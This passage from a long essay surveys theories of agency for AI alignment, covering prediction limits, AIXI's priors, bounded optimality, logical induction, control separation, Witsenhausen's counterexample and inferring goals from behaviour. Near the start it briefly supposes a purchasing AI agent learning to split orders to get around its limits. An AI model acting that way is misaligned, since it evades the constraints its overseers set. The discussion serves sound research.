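This is a good objection to studying corrigibility, or any other safety property, in isolation, but it doesn't show that researchers need a full theory of agency. They could study stability as a separate problem, and try to prove that a particular design keeps a particular property through the changes it can make. They could also restrict those changes. If the purchasing agent can't rewrite its own planning, its designers have less to worry about, although it might still learn to split orders. The objection is strongest against plans for AI systems that are free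 to redesign themselves.

It is also a problem for a general theory. *A hermeneutic net for agency* concedes that any concept about such agents is provisional, since whatever they add to themselves may change the meaning of the elements we already understand. No amount of theory would let people know everything about a very advanced agent in advance. Benson-Tilsen would presumably answer that some elements are more stable than others, and that a general theory is how we find out which.

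### A hundred concepts at once

*A hermeneutic net for agency* also argues against dividing up the subject, because its concepts depend on one another. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with an imaginary conversation about honesty. One speaker wants to make an AI system honest, ask it what each of its plans would lead to, and reject the bad ones. The other replies that if the system isn't already aiming at good results, all its plans may be bad, and rejecting them all would leave it harmless but useless.

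The first speaker suggests asking the system what it is trying to do, and training a second program to read the answers from the system's internal workings. Developers could train this program on facts they can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze, but they couldn't train it the same way on ideas that no human has had. Even a truthful report might not help, just as a chess beginner can't follow a grandmaster's plan to undermine a pawn chain until she learns what a pawn chain is. The speakers started with honesty, but they soon need an account of goals, beliefs, concepts and explanation.

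Benson-Tilsen lists about a hundred such concepts, from "agency" and "belief" to "boundary" and "subagent", and suggests analysing them all together. He worries that there may be no series of small improvements from our present concepts to the ones we need, because changing only one or two would make things worse. In Simon's terms, this would be a safe whose dials don't each click when set correctly. He describes his method as untested and just the obvious thing to try.

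A hundred concepts form almost 5,000 pairs, so it matters how many of the connections are important. Benson-Tilsen himself says that relatively few are essential, which is close to what Simon requires. Benson-Tilsen's method is also more sequential than it sounds. One analyses a concept such as "action" just far enough to help with its neighbours, moves on to "decision", and returns to "action" when something about decisions calls for it. Studying one aspect at a time and revising the work whenever a neighbouring field changes would be much the same. *A hermeneutical back-and-forth between different approaches to agency* (2023) recommends a modest version of this to philosophers, who would keep moving between human beings and bacteria, because those who start from human beings tend to set the standard for agency too high and those who start from bacteria tend to set it too low.

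A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay objected that many of the hundred concepts already belong to established subjects such as logic, probability and causal inference, and don't need redefining. The commenter proposed focusing on the concepts that are still unclear, including agency and value, defining them in terms of the established ones, and testing the resulting theories on AI agents in simulated worlds. Most of the concepts would then be settled in advance. The commenter admitted that the established theories might be wrong in some way that matters for alignment, but didn't think that possibility was worth betting on.

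Studying aspects separately also carries a risk that the theories may never fit together, as Newell complained of in psychology. Simon gives a small example of how this happens. People tend to remember a face as an outline, with the eyes, nose and mouth as headings and their details underneath. The outline doesn't record how the details of one feature relate to those of another. Untrained artists often get those relations wrong, even when they draw each feature carefully.

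### Engineering or science?

The disagreement is partly about what kind of problem AI safety is. Wyeth calls it an engineering problem because it aims to achieve something rather than understand something. He compares it to the Moon landing, which required new science but had a definite goal that determined which science to do.

The commenter who brought up Einstein's clocks replied that engineers normally know the relevant principles already, and only have to decide how much safety to pay for. By that standard, the commenter thought, AI safety has got about as far as spaceflight had with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, published in 1903. The equation relates a rocket's change in speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that is fuel:

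Δv = v × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second has to start out about 20 times as heavy as it finishes to gain 9 kilometres per second. Rocket designers need to know this, but they can't work out from it how to steer or land the rocket. Tsiolkovsky published the equation behind this calculation in 1903, 66 years before anyone stood on the Moon.

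Wyeth answered that an engineering problem can contain scientific ones. The commenter agreed, but thought the scientific part was so large that calling it a part was misleading. That dispute was mostly about a word, but there is still a practical disagreement about the order of work. Another commenter thought that before it makes sense to start on alignment, people may have to understand minds much better than evolution and genetics let us understand life. The biological equivalent might be knowing how to build a working mitochondrion from scratch. Wyeth would start on alignment now and use that work to find out which parts of the science are missing.

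AI developers have built capable agents by training large neural networks, with little help from any theory of agency. Wyeth suspects that even an agent that repeatedly improves itself would take very little theory to build, and notes that the self-improving systems theorists have designed are impractical by comparison. The developers' success supports his view that people can build agents without understanding agency in general. Benson-Tilsen can use the same success as a warning, since developers have learned to produce powerful effects without knowing what determines them.

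The history of steam power suggests that both could be right. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first good theory of heat engines, and boilers kept exploding long after that. Engineers made them much safer with valves, inspections and rules about the thickness of the metal, each of which dealt with one way boilers failed. They could address these failures one at a time partly because boilers didn't change their own design after passing inspection.

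## Do limits on computation rule out a compact theory?

Wyeth's doubts about an elegant theory of bounded agents come partly from theoretical computer science, where people can prove that no program of a certain kind exists. A proof that agency has no compact theory would be stronger evidence than any analogy with boilers, biology or physics. Nobody seems to have one, but Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) comes close. Legg studied prediction, which agents need to choose actions by their results. Solomonoff's method of prediction, on which AIXI relies, is short and very general, but no computer can run it. Legg asked whether a program that computers can run could be as short and as general.

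### A sequence to defeat every predictor

Legg's predictors are programs that read the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. They have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Even so, no predictor can learn every sequence that a computer could generate. To find a sequence that defeats a given predictor, one can run the predictor, write down the opposite of its guess, and repeat. Suppose it guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 again and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence is 101010…, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong even though the pattern is simple. Guessing at random hardly helps, because the sequence can always continue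 with the symbol that the predictor is less likely to guess.

This is a diagonal argument, and it also limits how short a powerful predictor can be. The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and instructions for reversing its guesses. Suppose the instructions take 100 bits. Every 900-bit predictor then fails on some sequence that a program of at most 1,000 bits can generate. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to 10,000 bits must therefore be more than 9,900 bits long. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be at least roughly that complex itself.

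Some very complex sequences are easy to learn, though. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that is all 0s from some point on, even if it starts with a million random digits. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program outputs the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. After n symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next symbol using the first one that fits the symbols so far. Only sequences that keep exceeding this time limit can require a complex predictor. By the 300th symbol, the limit is about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent is unlikely to meet anything that has done that much computation.

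This doesn't help real agents much, because the short predictor is far too slow. After 100 symbols, it could need about 10^60 steps to make its next guess. The diagonal argument also works against fast predictors. If a predictor takes one second to guess, a similar computer can generate a sequence that defeats it in only slightly more than a second per symbol. But that computer has to contain a copy of the predictor. The process that turns milk sour contains no copy of the tea-maker's predictor, whereas an opponent in a game might simulate her and do the opposite of what she expects. The argument therefore matters most for agents that compete with others of similar ability.

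### What nobody can prove

Legg's other main result is a limit on what can be proved about predictors. Suppose a mathematician wants a predictor that provably learns every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate. A computer could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some predictor does this, and then print that predictor. The search program might be 1,000 bits long, with another 20 bits to specify "a million". The printed predictor would then have a complexity of at most about 1,020 bits, because the search program would have generated it. But a predictor this powerful must have a complexity of nearly a million bits, so if the mathematician's axioms are consistent, no such proof exists.

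Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of axioms and computer, proofs of this kind are impossible beyond a complexity of around 1,000 bits. He infers that at some point people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. The same goes for agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict those rewards.

The theorem only rules out proving that a powerful predictor meets this particular standard. It doesn't stop anyone from building such a predictor or understanding how it works. People can still prove that a predictor meets an easier standard, as Legg does for sequences that programs can generate within 2^n steps. He suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors and asking how quickly the predictors learn, but expects this to be a much harder problem.

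### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems sound even more discouraging. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two methods of searching for a good option do equally well on average over all possible problems, provided neither tries the same option twice. Wolpert had already published similar results about learning.

For example, there are eight possible sequences of three binary symbols. Whatever a predictor guesses after seeing the first two symbols, it is right for half the sequences that start that way. The same is true of its earlier guesses, so every predictor gets an average of 1.5 symbols right across the eight sequences, whether it guesses that patterns will continue or break.

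This depends on giving every sequence the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future. Nearly all of those sequences have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in 500 sequences of 100 symbols can be described in 90 bits or less. In a world like that, the tea-maker could open a thousand fresh cartons of milk and learn nothing about the next one. The theorems rule out a method that works without any assumptions, but one set of assumptions might still suit all the worlds agents actually live in.

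### When AIXI starts with the wrong beliefs

AIXI assumes that environments with shorter programs are more probable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to this use of Occam's razor in the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, but supports judging agents by their decisions in a wide range of environments. Another problem is that the length of a program depends on the universal computer that runs it. This hardly matters for prediction, because changing the computer raises the limit on the number of mistakes by only a fixed amount. But Jan Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter enormously for an agent.

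Suppose AIXI faces a machine with a steady button and a risky button, and only two programs could be running it. Under both, the steady button always gives a reward of 5. Under one program, the risky button always gives 12. Under the other, pressing the risky button once ends all rewards permanently. We can choose a universal computer on which the program with the trap is one bit shorter, so that AIXI in effect gives it a probability of 2/3. With 100 presses left, the steady button is worth 500 in total, while the risky one has an expected value of 1/3 × 1,200 = 400.

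AIXI presses the steady button and gets 5. Both programs predicted this, so their probabilities don't change, and AIXI keeps pressing that button for the rest of its life, even if there is no trap. A predictor with bad initial beliefs can recover because it sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, but an agent may not, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable universal computer can make AIXI follow any computable policy for as long as that policy has reasonable prospects of reward. They also undermine the guarantee that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, by showing that every policy has this property. For any policy, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of universal computer.

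More exploration would help. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average reward approaches the best available, whichever universal computer it uses. But it sometimes has to explore in ways it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by falling into a trap, since the best reward available there may be close to nothing.

None of this lengthens AIXI's definition, but the definition doesn't determine what an agent will do until someone specifies its initial beliefs. If those are chosen poorly, even unlimited computing power may not make up for it. Legg's theorems raise a similar problem, because they show that a powerful predictor must be complex, and something has to supply that complexity.

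### Choosing a program instead of an action

An agent that has to decide how long to spend deciding seems to face an endless series of decisions. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this by comparing whole programs instead of actions. On their definition, the best program for a machine M in a set of environments E is

l_opt = arg max(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, E)

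where L_M is the set of programs the machine can run and V is the average utility of running program l, including the effects of any delay. An agent that runs this program is bounded-optimal. It doesn't have to work out how long to think, because its designer has in effect chosen that for it. And since the machine can run only a finite number of programs, at least one of them must be the best.

Their example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose the machine has a quick procedure, which takes 2 seconds and is right about 40 per cent of letters, and a thorough one, which takes 6 seconds and is right about 90 per cent. When its time is up, it uses the answer from the best procedure it has finished. The table gives its chance of sorting a letter correctly:

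| Program | Next letter after 5 seconds | Next letter after 7 seconds | Next letter at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Thorough only | 0 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Quick, then thorough | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The machine needs only one procedure if the arrival time of the next letter is known in advance. When that time is uncertain, it does better to run several procedures in sequence, so that it has an earlier answer to fall back on. In Russell and Subramanian's simulations of a similar sorter, with about six letters arriving each minute, the best sequence outperformed the best single procedure by about 7 per cent with the same computing power.

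They also found a program that doesn't need to be designed for a particular deadline. It runs the best procedure for a time limit of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. Suppose a specially designed program would answer after t seconds. The first time limit of at least t is less than 2t, and the general program finishes that stage within 4t seconds of starting. On a machine four times as fast, it therefore has an equally good answer within t seconds. This result needs some conditions, such as a way to tell when the program should stop, but it covers a wide range of deadlines and procedures.

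Beyond simple cases like this one, finding the best program may be hopeless. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, and the number of ways to set them has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian warn that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". They hope to get more general results from a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as any other program does on the original machine. This standard would also make the theory depend less on the details of a particular computer.

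### Betting on mathematics

A bounded agent can also be uncertain about things that it could in principle work out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and in logic every statement implies anything that can be proved. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7, before calculating anything.

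*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that an agent with limited time can meet. It treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a prediction market for mathematical statements, where each share in a true statement pays $1 and the agent has to buy and sell at its own prices. Roughly, the agent meets the standard if no trader who can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits using a polynomial-time strategy. In such a strategy, the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far.

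Suppose the agent keeps pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. About a tenth of them turn out to be true, so a trader who sells a share in each makes an average profit of 10 cents per share. After a thousand sales she has about $100, and she can carry on for ever. An agent that meets the standard therefore has to move its prices towards 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. It can do this long before it can calculate the digits.

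Money-pump arguments require that nobody can exploit an agent's choices. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken a similar requirement so that it covers only traders with limited computing time, and they describe an algorithm that satisfies it. Other researchers had proposed various conditions for reasoning well about claims that an agent has not yet proved or disproved. For example, an agent's probabilities should match how often it is right, and it shouldn't be certain of a claim without proof. Versions of many of these conditions follow from the weakened requirement.

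The algorithm also handles a relative of Legg's diagonal argument. If a statement is true exactly when the agent prices it below 50 cents, any price seems wrong. As the agent meets more such statements, its prices for them approach 50 cents, and no trader within the time limit can profit from them indefinitely.

This is a good example of what a compact theory of a bounded agent might look like, but it covers only one aspect of agency. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, so it could have foolish beliefs for a very long time before they take effect.

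### Paying for information

For choices between options, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, offer an even more compact theory. Before thinking about its options, an agent would choose option x with probability p₀(x), its prior. After thinking, it chooses x with probability

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)) / Z

where U(x) is the utility of x, and Z is the sum of p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)) over all the options, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β represents the agent's resources. These probabilities are the ones that maximise

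Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / p₀(x)]

which is expected utility minus a charge for moving away from the prior. The charge takes the form of a logarithm because of three assumptions about the cost of ruling out possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability of what is left, it is higher when that probability is lower, and the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing eight equally likely options down to one therefore costs the same as halving the number of options three times.

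Suppose an agent has two options with equal prior probabilities and utilities of 1 and 0. At β = 1, it chooses the better one with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.73:

| β | Probability of choosing the better option | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 bits |
| Approaching infinity | Approaching 1 | Approaching 1 bit |

Thinking has diminishing returns in this model. The first 0.16 bits raise the agent's expected utility by 0.23, and the next 0.78 bits raise it by only about 0.26 more. Habits also affect choices, through the prior. If the tea-maker chooses tea nine times out of ten without thinking, but coffee's utility is higher by 1 today, she chooses coffee with a probability of only 0.23 at β = 1, but 0.94 at β = 5.

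The model approaches expected utility maximisation, the theory of ideal agents, as resources grow. As β increases without limit, the probability that the agent chooses the best option, or one of the best if there is a tie, approaches 1, so long as its prior doesn't rule that option out.

Many other rules would also pass this test, so observations of real agents are needed to find out which one describes them best. The formula does predict that the stakes matter. For example, raising the better option's utility from 1 to 2 raises the probability of choosing it from 0.73 to 0.88 at β = 1. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) applies Ortega and Braun's formula to human choices and assumes that people neither know nor control their own β.

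The formula also corresponds to a procedure that an agent could follow. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), the agent draws an option at random from its prior, decides whether it is good enough, and draws again if it isn't. In the example with β = 5, it would always accept the option with a utility of 1 and accept the other about once in 150 times, so it would need about two draws on average. It would still need only about two draws if it had a million options and half of them were good, because it doesn't have to compare them all.

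But this procedure assumes that the agent can find the utility of any option in a fixed number of steps. For a chess player, finding out how good a move is can be almost the whole problem. The amount of computation a choice takes also depends on how the agent makes it. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) compares two ways of searching a list. Finding one name among a million takes about 500,000 comparisons on average if one goes through the list in order, but only about 20 if the list is alphabetical and one keeps halving it. Both searches yield the same information, about 20 bits. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the model could serve as a baseline for cases without such constraints.

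The agent in the model can't reason about its own resources either. The tea-maker might decide to think about a choice for another minute, but in the formula β is fixed from the start. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) points out that this makes the model fundamentally different from Russell's work on agents that reason about their own reasoning.

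### Short algorithms and short theories

Legg concludes that there is no elegant and highly general theory of prediction, but this applies to what he calls constructive theories, which are in effect descriptions of algorithms that make the predictions. A theory of agency has to explain how agents work, including why they fail. It doesn't have to be an agent itself or do well in every environment. Similarly, no key opens every lock, but a short account of how a key's notches lift the pins can explain any ordinary key, once someone has measured its notches.

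One of Legg's own predictors shows how large the difference can be. It can learn any sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. It runs all these programs side by side, waits until a certain number of them have produced enough symbols, and uses one that fits the sequence so far to predict the next symbol. This number is how many of the programs go on producing symbols forever. When n is large, no short program can calculate it, so the predictor has to store it, and it takes up nearly all of the predictor's length. By Legg's theorem the predictor must be complex, yet it takes only a few sentences to explain how it works. Bounded optimality similarly has a one-line definition, although the program that meets it for a particular computer could be 67 million bits long.

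A short theory of this kind leaves something to fill in, such as a stored number, a program or a prior. If that part accounts for most of the behavior, as Wyeth suspects concepts and shortcuts do in bounded agents, the theory may explain very little about any particular agent. As with active inference, how much the theory explains depends largely on whether we can find the missing part separately, for example by estimating the tea-maker's prior and β from one week's choices and using them to predict the next week's.

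The compact theories of bounded agents also measure the agents' limits in different ways. Russell and Subramanian limit the machine that runs the agent's program, Garrabrant and colleagues limit the computing time of the traders who might exploit the agent's beliefs, and Ortega and Braun penalize information processing. The two ways of searching a list show that one can't simply convert information into computing time. A unified theory of bounded agents would have to relate these limits to one another, and Legg's theorems don't rule that out.

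## Can goals, perception and action be studied apart?

Researchers wouldn't need a unified theory of bounded agents if each aspect of agency had a good theory of its own. Separate theories can be approximately right when the links between aspects are weak, a condition Simon called near-decomposability. Control theorists can prove that perception and action separate completely in some problems where the two are closely linked, and that they don't separate in other problems that look similar.

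### A problem that separates exactly

Suppose a café wants to keep an urn of water at 90°C. Every minute a controller reads a thermometer and then warms or cools the water. Let x be the number of degrees by which the water is too hot, u the adjustment (negative if it cools the water), w a random disturbance, y the reading and v the thermometer's error:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

The disturbances and the thermometer's errors are Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve, and the disturbances have a variance of 1. The controller should keep the average of x² + u² as low as possible, which penalizes large errors and large adjustments heavily.

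If the controller knew the temperature exactly, it would do best to remove a fixed share K of the error each minute. To find K, let Px² be the extra cost of starting x degrees out. Choosing the best adjustment gives

P = 1 + P / (1 + P), so P ≈ 1.618

K = P / (1 + P) ≈ 0.618

The thermometer doesn't appear in these equations.

A controller with an imperfect thermometer also has to estimate the temperature. It predicts the next reading, and when the reading differs from the prediction, it moves its estimate by a share L of the difference. If V is the variance of the thermometer's errors and M is the variance of the prediction's errors, then

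M = MV / (M + V) + 1

L = M / (M + V)

The costs don't appear in these equations. When V rises from 1 to 2, M rises from 1.618 to 2 and L falls from 0.618 to 0.5:

| Variance of thermometer's errors | L (estimation) | K (control) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.618 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.618 | 2.62 |

Suppose the controller predicts that the water is at 90°C and the thermometer reads 92°C. With the better of the two imperfect thermometers, it estimates that the water is 1.24 degrees too hot and cools it by 0.76 degrees. With the worse one, it estimates that the water is 1 degree too hot and cools it by 0.62 degrees. It removes the same share of the estimated error in both cases.

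This is an example of the separation principle, which holds for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. One engineer can design the estimator without knowing what the water is for, while another designs the controller without knowing how accurate the thermometer is, and the combined system will be as good as any joint design. Simon published an early result of this kind in 1956, about planning with quadratic costs.

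The principle holds because the controller can subtract the effects of its own adjustments, so no adjustment makes the next reading more or less informative. An estimation error also adds the same amount to the expected penalty at any temperature. If scalding water were much worse than lukewarm water, the controller would have to account for the uncertainty in its estimate and leave a wider margin with a poor thermometer.

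The two engineers still need the same world model. If the heater were twice as powerful as they thought, both designs would be wrong. The principle therefore separates perception from goals, but it doesn't separate either from the world model.

### Actions that gather information

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum began to study what he called dual control, in which an action both steers a system and reveals something about it. Examples are the tea-maker sniffing the milk and AIXI trying the risky button.

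Suppose the café's urn has a new, unlabelled dial, and turning it to the right is as likely to warm the water as to cool it. The water is 2 degrees too hot, and the controller can turn the dial twice. To keep the sums simple, we assume that nothing disturbs the water, the thermometer is accurate to half a degree, and the only penalty is the squared error after each turn.

Turning the dial has no effect on average, because the two possibilities cancel out. A controller that acted on this estimate would leave the dial alone, for a loss of 2² + 2² = 8. It would also learn nothing, so it would never turn the dial however long it ran.

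A better controller first turns the dial enough to change the temperature by half a degree. The water is then either 2.5 or 1.5 degrees too hot, with an average squared error of 4.25. The change shows which way the dial works, so the next turn removes the error completely. The expected total squared error stays at 4.25, a little over half the other controller's.

Nobody could design this controller by finding the best estimator and the best controller separately. Any first turn of the dial raises the expected error after it, so the turn is worthwhile only for what the controller will learn. How far to turn the dial depends on the thermometer's accuracy, which had no effect on K in the original problem.

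A partially observable Markov decision process can represent all this, with the direction of the dial as part of the hidden state. Revising the probabilities is still a separate task that doesn't depend on the agent's goals. But choosing an action means planning for everything the agent might come to believe, which soon takes too much computation. Engineers often use a simpler controller instead and add small experiments to it. So a formalism can unify perception and action even when nobody can solve the combined problem exactly.

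### Two workers who can't talk

Even when everyone knows how the dial works, separation can fail if two controllers don't share a memory. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist, published an example with only two decisions. Suppose the café has a morning worker and an afternoon worker. The morning worker knows exactly how far the water is from 90°C, but pays for any adjustment. The afternoon worker can adjust the water for free, but has only a noisy thermometer and doesn't know what the morning worker saw or did. They can agree on rules in advance, and want to minimise

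J = k² × E[u₁²] + E[(x₁ − u₂)²]

Here u₁ is the morning adjustment, x₁ is the error it leaves, and u₂ is the amount the afternoon worker then subtracts from that error. In the standard benchmark, the initial error has a standard deviation σ of 5, the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.2, so each squared degree of morning adjustment adds a penalty of 0.04.

The system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the penalties are quadratic, as in the original urn problem, so one might expect linear rules to be best. If the morning worker does nothing, the afternoon worker is left with an expected squared error of 25/26, or about 0.962. If the morning worker removes the whole error, the penalty for the adjustments is 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best linear rule removes about 4 per cent of the error, for a total penalty of 0.96, which is hardly better than doing nothing.

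In Witsenhausen's alternative, the morning worker leaves the water exactly 5 degrees too hot if it is too hot at all, and exactly 5 degrees too cold otherwise. If the water is 3 degrees too hot, the morning worker heats it by another 2 degrees, for a penalty of 0.16. This makes the error larger, but it also signals the error's size to the afternoon worker. When the afternoon worker's thermometer shows an error of 4.3 degrees, the true error is almost certainly 5, and the afternoon worker can remove all of it.

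Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, give the cost of this rule as about 0.404, less than half that of the best linear rule. Rules with more levels are better still. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, compare several, including one with seven slightly sloping steps at about 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9 degrees:

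| Morning rule | Cost of morning adjustments | Cost of remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two levels | 0.404 | Almost 0 | 0.404 |
| Seven sloping steps | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |

In *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012), Kron, Gattami and colleagues reduced the total to 0.16692462, the lowest known at the time. The true minimum could be much lower. According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), the lowest known total was still 12.5 times the proven lower bound, though that bound is loose.

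The example shows that improving one aspect of an agent at a time can fail. If the afternoon worker uses a linear rule, the morning worker's best response is also linear, and vice versa. A team that started with linear rules and took turns improving them would therefore never find the two-level rule. Each worker would be doing as well as possible given the other's rule, but the team's cost would be nearly six times the lowest known. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2025) explains that the way the problem divides information makes it non-convex, so a series of small improvements may not lead to the best solution.

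The usual way to plan in stages is to solve the last decision first and work backwards. Telsang and colleagues point out that this fails here because the afternoon worker hasn't seen what the morning worker saw. They derive an equation for each of the two rules, and each equation contains the other rule.

If the afternoon worker also knew the initial error, the morning worker could do nothing, the afternoon worker could remove the whole error, and the penalty would be zero. Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules are optimal in linear, Gaussian and quadratic problems if each controller knows everything known to the earlier controllers whose actions affect what it observes. An agent with a perfect memory meets this condition. A company whose departments don't talk to each other may not, and neither may a person who forgets why she did something earlier. The example therefore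 matters most for bounded agents and for theories of subagents.

Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when a linear rule is best. By their formula, if the initial error has a standard deviation of 5, the morning worker's adjustments would have to cost about a hundred times as much as in the benchmark for a linear rule to be best. They also claim that whenever a linear rule is not best, the best morning rule is not "tame". Tame functions include everything that can be defined with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, so if Lu and Li are right, the best rule in those cases cannot be defined that way, even though the problem can be stated in one line.

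Other mathematicians need to check this result, because it comes from a recent preprint in which Lu and Li used AI to expand their arguments into detailed derivations. It also conflicts with earlier work by Telsang and colleagues, who found that the best rules were almost exactly linear when k and the initial standard deviation are both 1. Lu and Li's formula implies that a linear rule is best only if k is at least 1.57. They searched numerically for better rules at 192 settings and beat the best linear rule at 39, all on the side of the boundary where they expected to. But they found no improvement at 67 other settings on that side, and suggest that the gains there may come only from very rare temperatures. If so, the disagreement makes little practical difference.

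### The same choices from different beliefs

The engineers in these examples know the costs and the probabilities. People who study an existing agent usually have to infer them from its behavior, and it may be impossible to distinguish its beliefs from its goals.

The tea-maker gives fresh milk a probability of 0.7, and adding milk has an expected utility of 7 for her, against 6 for drinking her tea black. A second account of her fits just as well:

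| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the milk is fresh | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Utility of adding milk, if it is fresh | 10 | 14 |
| Utility of adding milk, if it is sour | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of black tea, if the milk is fresh | 6 | 8.4 |
| Utility of black tea, if the milk is sour | 6 | 3.6 |
| Expected utility of adding milk | 7 | 7 |
| Expected utility of black tea | 6 | 6 |

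The second account comes from multiplying each utility in the first by the old probability of its state and dividing by the new one. This leaves every product of probability and utility unchanged, so both accounts predict the same choice from any set of options that don't affect the milk. The same method works for any other probability between 0 and 1.

The second account uses state-dependent utility, where the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. It seems odd to care whether the milk in the fridge is sour while drinking black tea, but other cases are more natural. In a letter to Savage in 1971, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather win money if she lives than if she dies, because he would hardly care about money if she died.

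Suppose £100 is worth 10 to him if she lives and 2 if she dies. A bet that pays £100 if she lives has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. A bet that pays £100 if a coin lands heads has an expected utility of 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 3. He prefers the bet on her survival, though he considers the two events equally probable. An observer who assumed that £100 was worth the same to him either way would conclude that he put her chance of survival at 5/6.

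Savage gets a single probability for each state by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Two of his conditions express part of this assumption. One requires that if someone prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it whichever state occurs. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on. Someone like the husband in Aumann's example can meet both conditions, since he would prefer £100 to nothing whether or not his wife survives, and he might prefer to bet on her survival whatever the prize. The conditions guarantee that one can describe his choices with utilities that don't depend on the state, but the probabilities in that description may not match his real beliefs.

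Other evidence can help. Someone could offer the tea-maker a carton that was more likely to be fresh, even though she was going to drink her tea black. She would pay for it only on the second account, because there she values black tea more when the milk is fresh. The economist Jacques Drèze developed a theory based on choices that change how probable the states are. This approach wouldn't work for states that nobody can influence, such as tomorrow's weather. One could also ask her what she believes, or find out how many of her last hundred cartons were fresh, but that evidence goes beyond her choices.

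### Bad planning or unusual goals?

People also make mistakes, which makes it even harder to learn what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly how a person's surroundings work and what she would do in every situation (her policy). The observer wants to split this policy into a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns goals into a policy and includes all her biases and mistakes.

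Any reward function fits any policy if one chooses a suitable planner. For example, all these accounts of the tea-maker predict the same behaviour:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Tea | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| To avoid tea | So badly that she usually ends up with tea |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | She always does what is most rewarding at that moment |

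An observer who knew that a person always planned perfectly could rule out many wrong goals by watching her in enough different situations. Without some assumption like this, even a complete record of what she would do in every situation would not help the observer rule them out. An assistant that acted on a wrong account of her goals could also do a lot of damage. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some possible reward function.

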